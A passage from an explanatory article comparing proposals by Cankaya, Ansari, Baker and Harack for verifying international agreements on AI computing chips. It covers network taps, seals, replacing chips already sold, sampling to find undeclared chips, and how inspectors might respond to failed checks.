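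Cankaya's proposal requires the least trust in chips. Each side would distrust any processor it had not made and assembled at home, even after inspecting it. Network taps would send the inspecting state only hashes of the traffic. The inspecting state could later pick some of these hashes at random, and the inspected state would supply the matching data to an isolated room at the same site. There, at least three sets of computers would check the data, one trusted by each side and one by a third party, and no result would leave the room unless their results matched. Most of the parts that both sides have to trust are simple optical ones, such as fused glass fibres that split a signal, which an inspector can examine under a microscope.

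Cankaya calls PUFs and seals "a helpful layer of defense", but not one to rely on alone. He thinks full assurance against tampering by a highly capable state is unlikely in the near future and may never be possible, so cameras, sensors or vetted guards would monitor the site. Inspectors would check cables, any seals and who made each device, without examining the silicon in depth. If an optical part needed destructive examination, technicians could replace it and send the original to a laboratory.

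### Old chips, small violations and slow replacement

The next table compares the four approaches on the points that matter most for authentication.

| Source | Trust in the chip's maker | Chips already sold | Cheating it could tolerate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari | Inspectors must be able to detect sabotage | Most would lack the new meters and off-switches | A few altered chips | Six to eight years or more for the key mechanisms |
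| Baker and colleagues | Too weak to rely on alone | Add taps and sensors, or replace the chips | Computing below the scale of thousands of chips for months | Staff-based checks soon, secure chips much later |
| Harack and colleagues | Joint inspection and monitoring should reduce the need for it | Enclosures and network equipment could cover them | Depends on the rule and on what one altered chip could do | Perhaps months for simple devices, a few years for a full system |
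| Cankaya | None in a rival's chips | Add equipment around them | Amounts too small to matter | Aims for weeks or months |

The strongest argument for putting equipment around the chip is that many chips are already in use. Baker and colleagues point out that makers usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's hardware after manufacture. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and factories would need time to make the replacements. A faulty network tap would be much cheaper to replace.

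Ansari takes his timetable for secure chips from CNAS, which allowed up to four years for development and another four for the chips to become widespread. If work began in January 2027, that would happen between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. He estimates that governments may lose their leverage over chip production between about 2032 and 2036, as manufacturing spreads to more countries and training moves to smaller, scattered sites. Both estimates are rough, but they leave little room for delay.

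The shorter timetables also deserve some caution. Cankaya's timetable of weeks or months is a design goal, and he lists basic open questions about his system, including how to install the taps securely and power them. Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps, which would monitor all the traffic between individual chips, would require companies to redesign the hardware next to them. For an agreement in the next few years, guarded sites and added equipment still look more realistic than a new generation of trusted chips. Fingerprints and seals would have a supporting role, showing that nobody had moved or replaced the equipment since the last visit.

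### Chips that nobody declared

All these checks start from hardware that the inspected state has shown to inspectors. Even perfect authentication of the chips in a declared data centre would not reveal a second, hidden data centre, and neither would sampling, because the sample is drawn only from declared chips.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors choose chips at random from factory production records and follow them from manufacture to destruction. Suppose makers had produced 5 million accelerators and a state had hidden 5,000, enough for the large-scale computing that their report is concerned with. The hidden chips would be 0.1% of the total, so inspectors who tried to trace 3,000 chips would have about a 95% chance of selecting at least one hidden chip.

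Finding out that a missing chip was hidden would be harder. If owners had innocently lost track of 1% of all chips, the sample would contain about 30 missing chips with ordinary explanations and three that the state had hidden. Hard-to-forge identities would stop the state from presenting substitutes for the three, but it could still claim they were scrapped years ago. This excuse would be more believable for chips sold before anyone kept good records. The team thinks inspectors could perhaps establish later where many older chips are and who owns them.

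The method also fails if the factory's records are false. A state with its own chip factories could omit part of their output from the records, which makes domestic production a bigger problem than smuggling. Ansari cites a count of fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make sufficiently advanced chips in 2023, few enough that inspectors could plausibly watch them all. The number may grow as China and others invest.

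States can look for hidden sites without permission, using satellites, data on electricity supply and spies. Harack and colleagues see this as an important check on false declarations, since a large data centre needs a lot of power. But a government that learns of a site from a spy may withhold the evidence to protect the source. Small sites are harder to find, and the Oxford team assumes that developers will be able to spread training across many of them with little loss of efficiency.

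Military chips are particularly hard to verify, because a state may refuse to say where they are. Harack and colleagues suggest that a state could publicly take responsibility for such chips without giving their location, and prove its claims in other ways, including challenge inspections. Inspectors would need to be able to identify each chip to confirm that the one they were shown was the one on the list.

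### After a failed check

Suppose a Chinese inspector finds that 12 accelerators in Texas no longer match their recorded fingerprints. The operator might have replaced them, or a technician might have cleaned them with the wrong solvent. Cankaya warns that a state could use such ambiguity to pass off cheating as a malfunction. But if inspectors treated every fault as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse. He wants the two sides to test the system beforehand to learn its usual false alarms, and to agree on a procedure for investigating alarms that don't fit those patterns.

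Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity. The inspecting state could ask for an explanation, investigate the site, demand more intrusive checks there, ask for a temporary halt to the computers involved, or impose partial penalties. For the 12 accelerators, it could ask to take several to a laboratory. At $30,000 each, losing them would cost the operator little, and a refusal would itself be suspicious.
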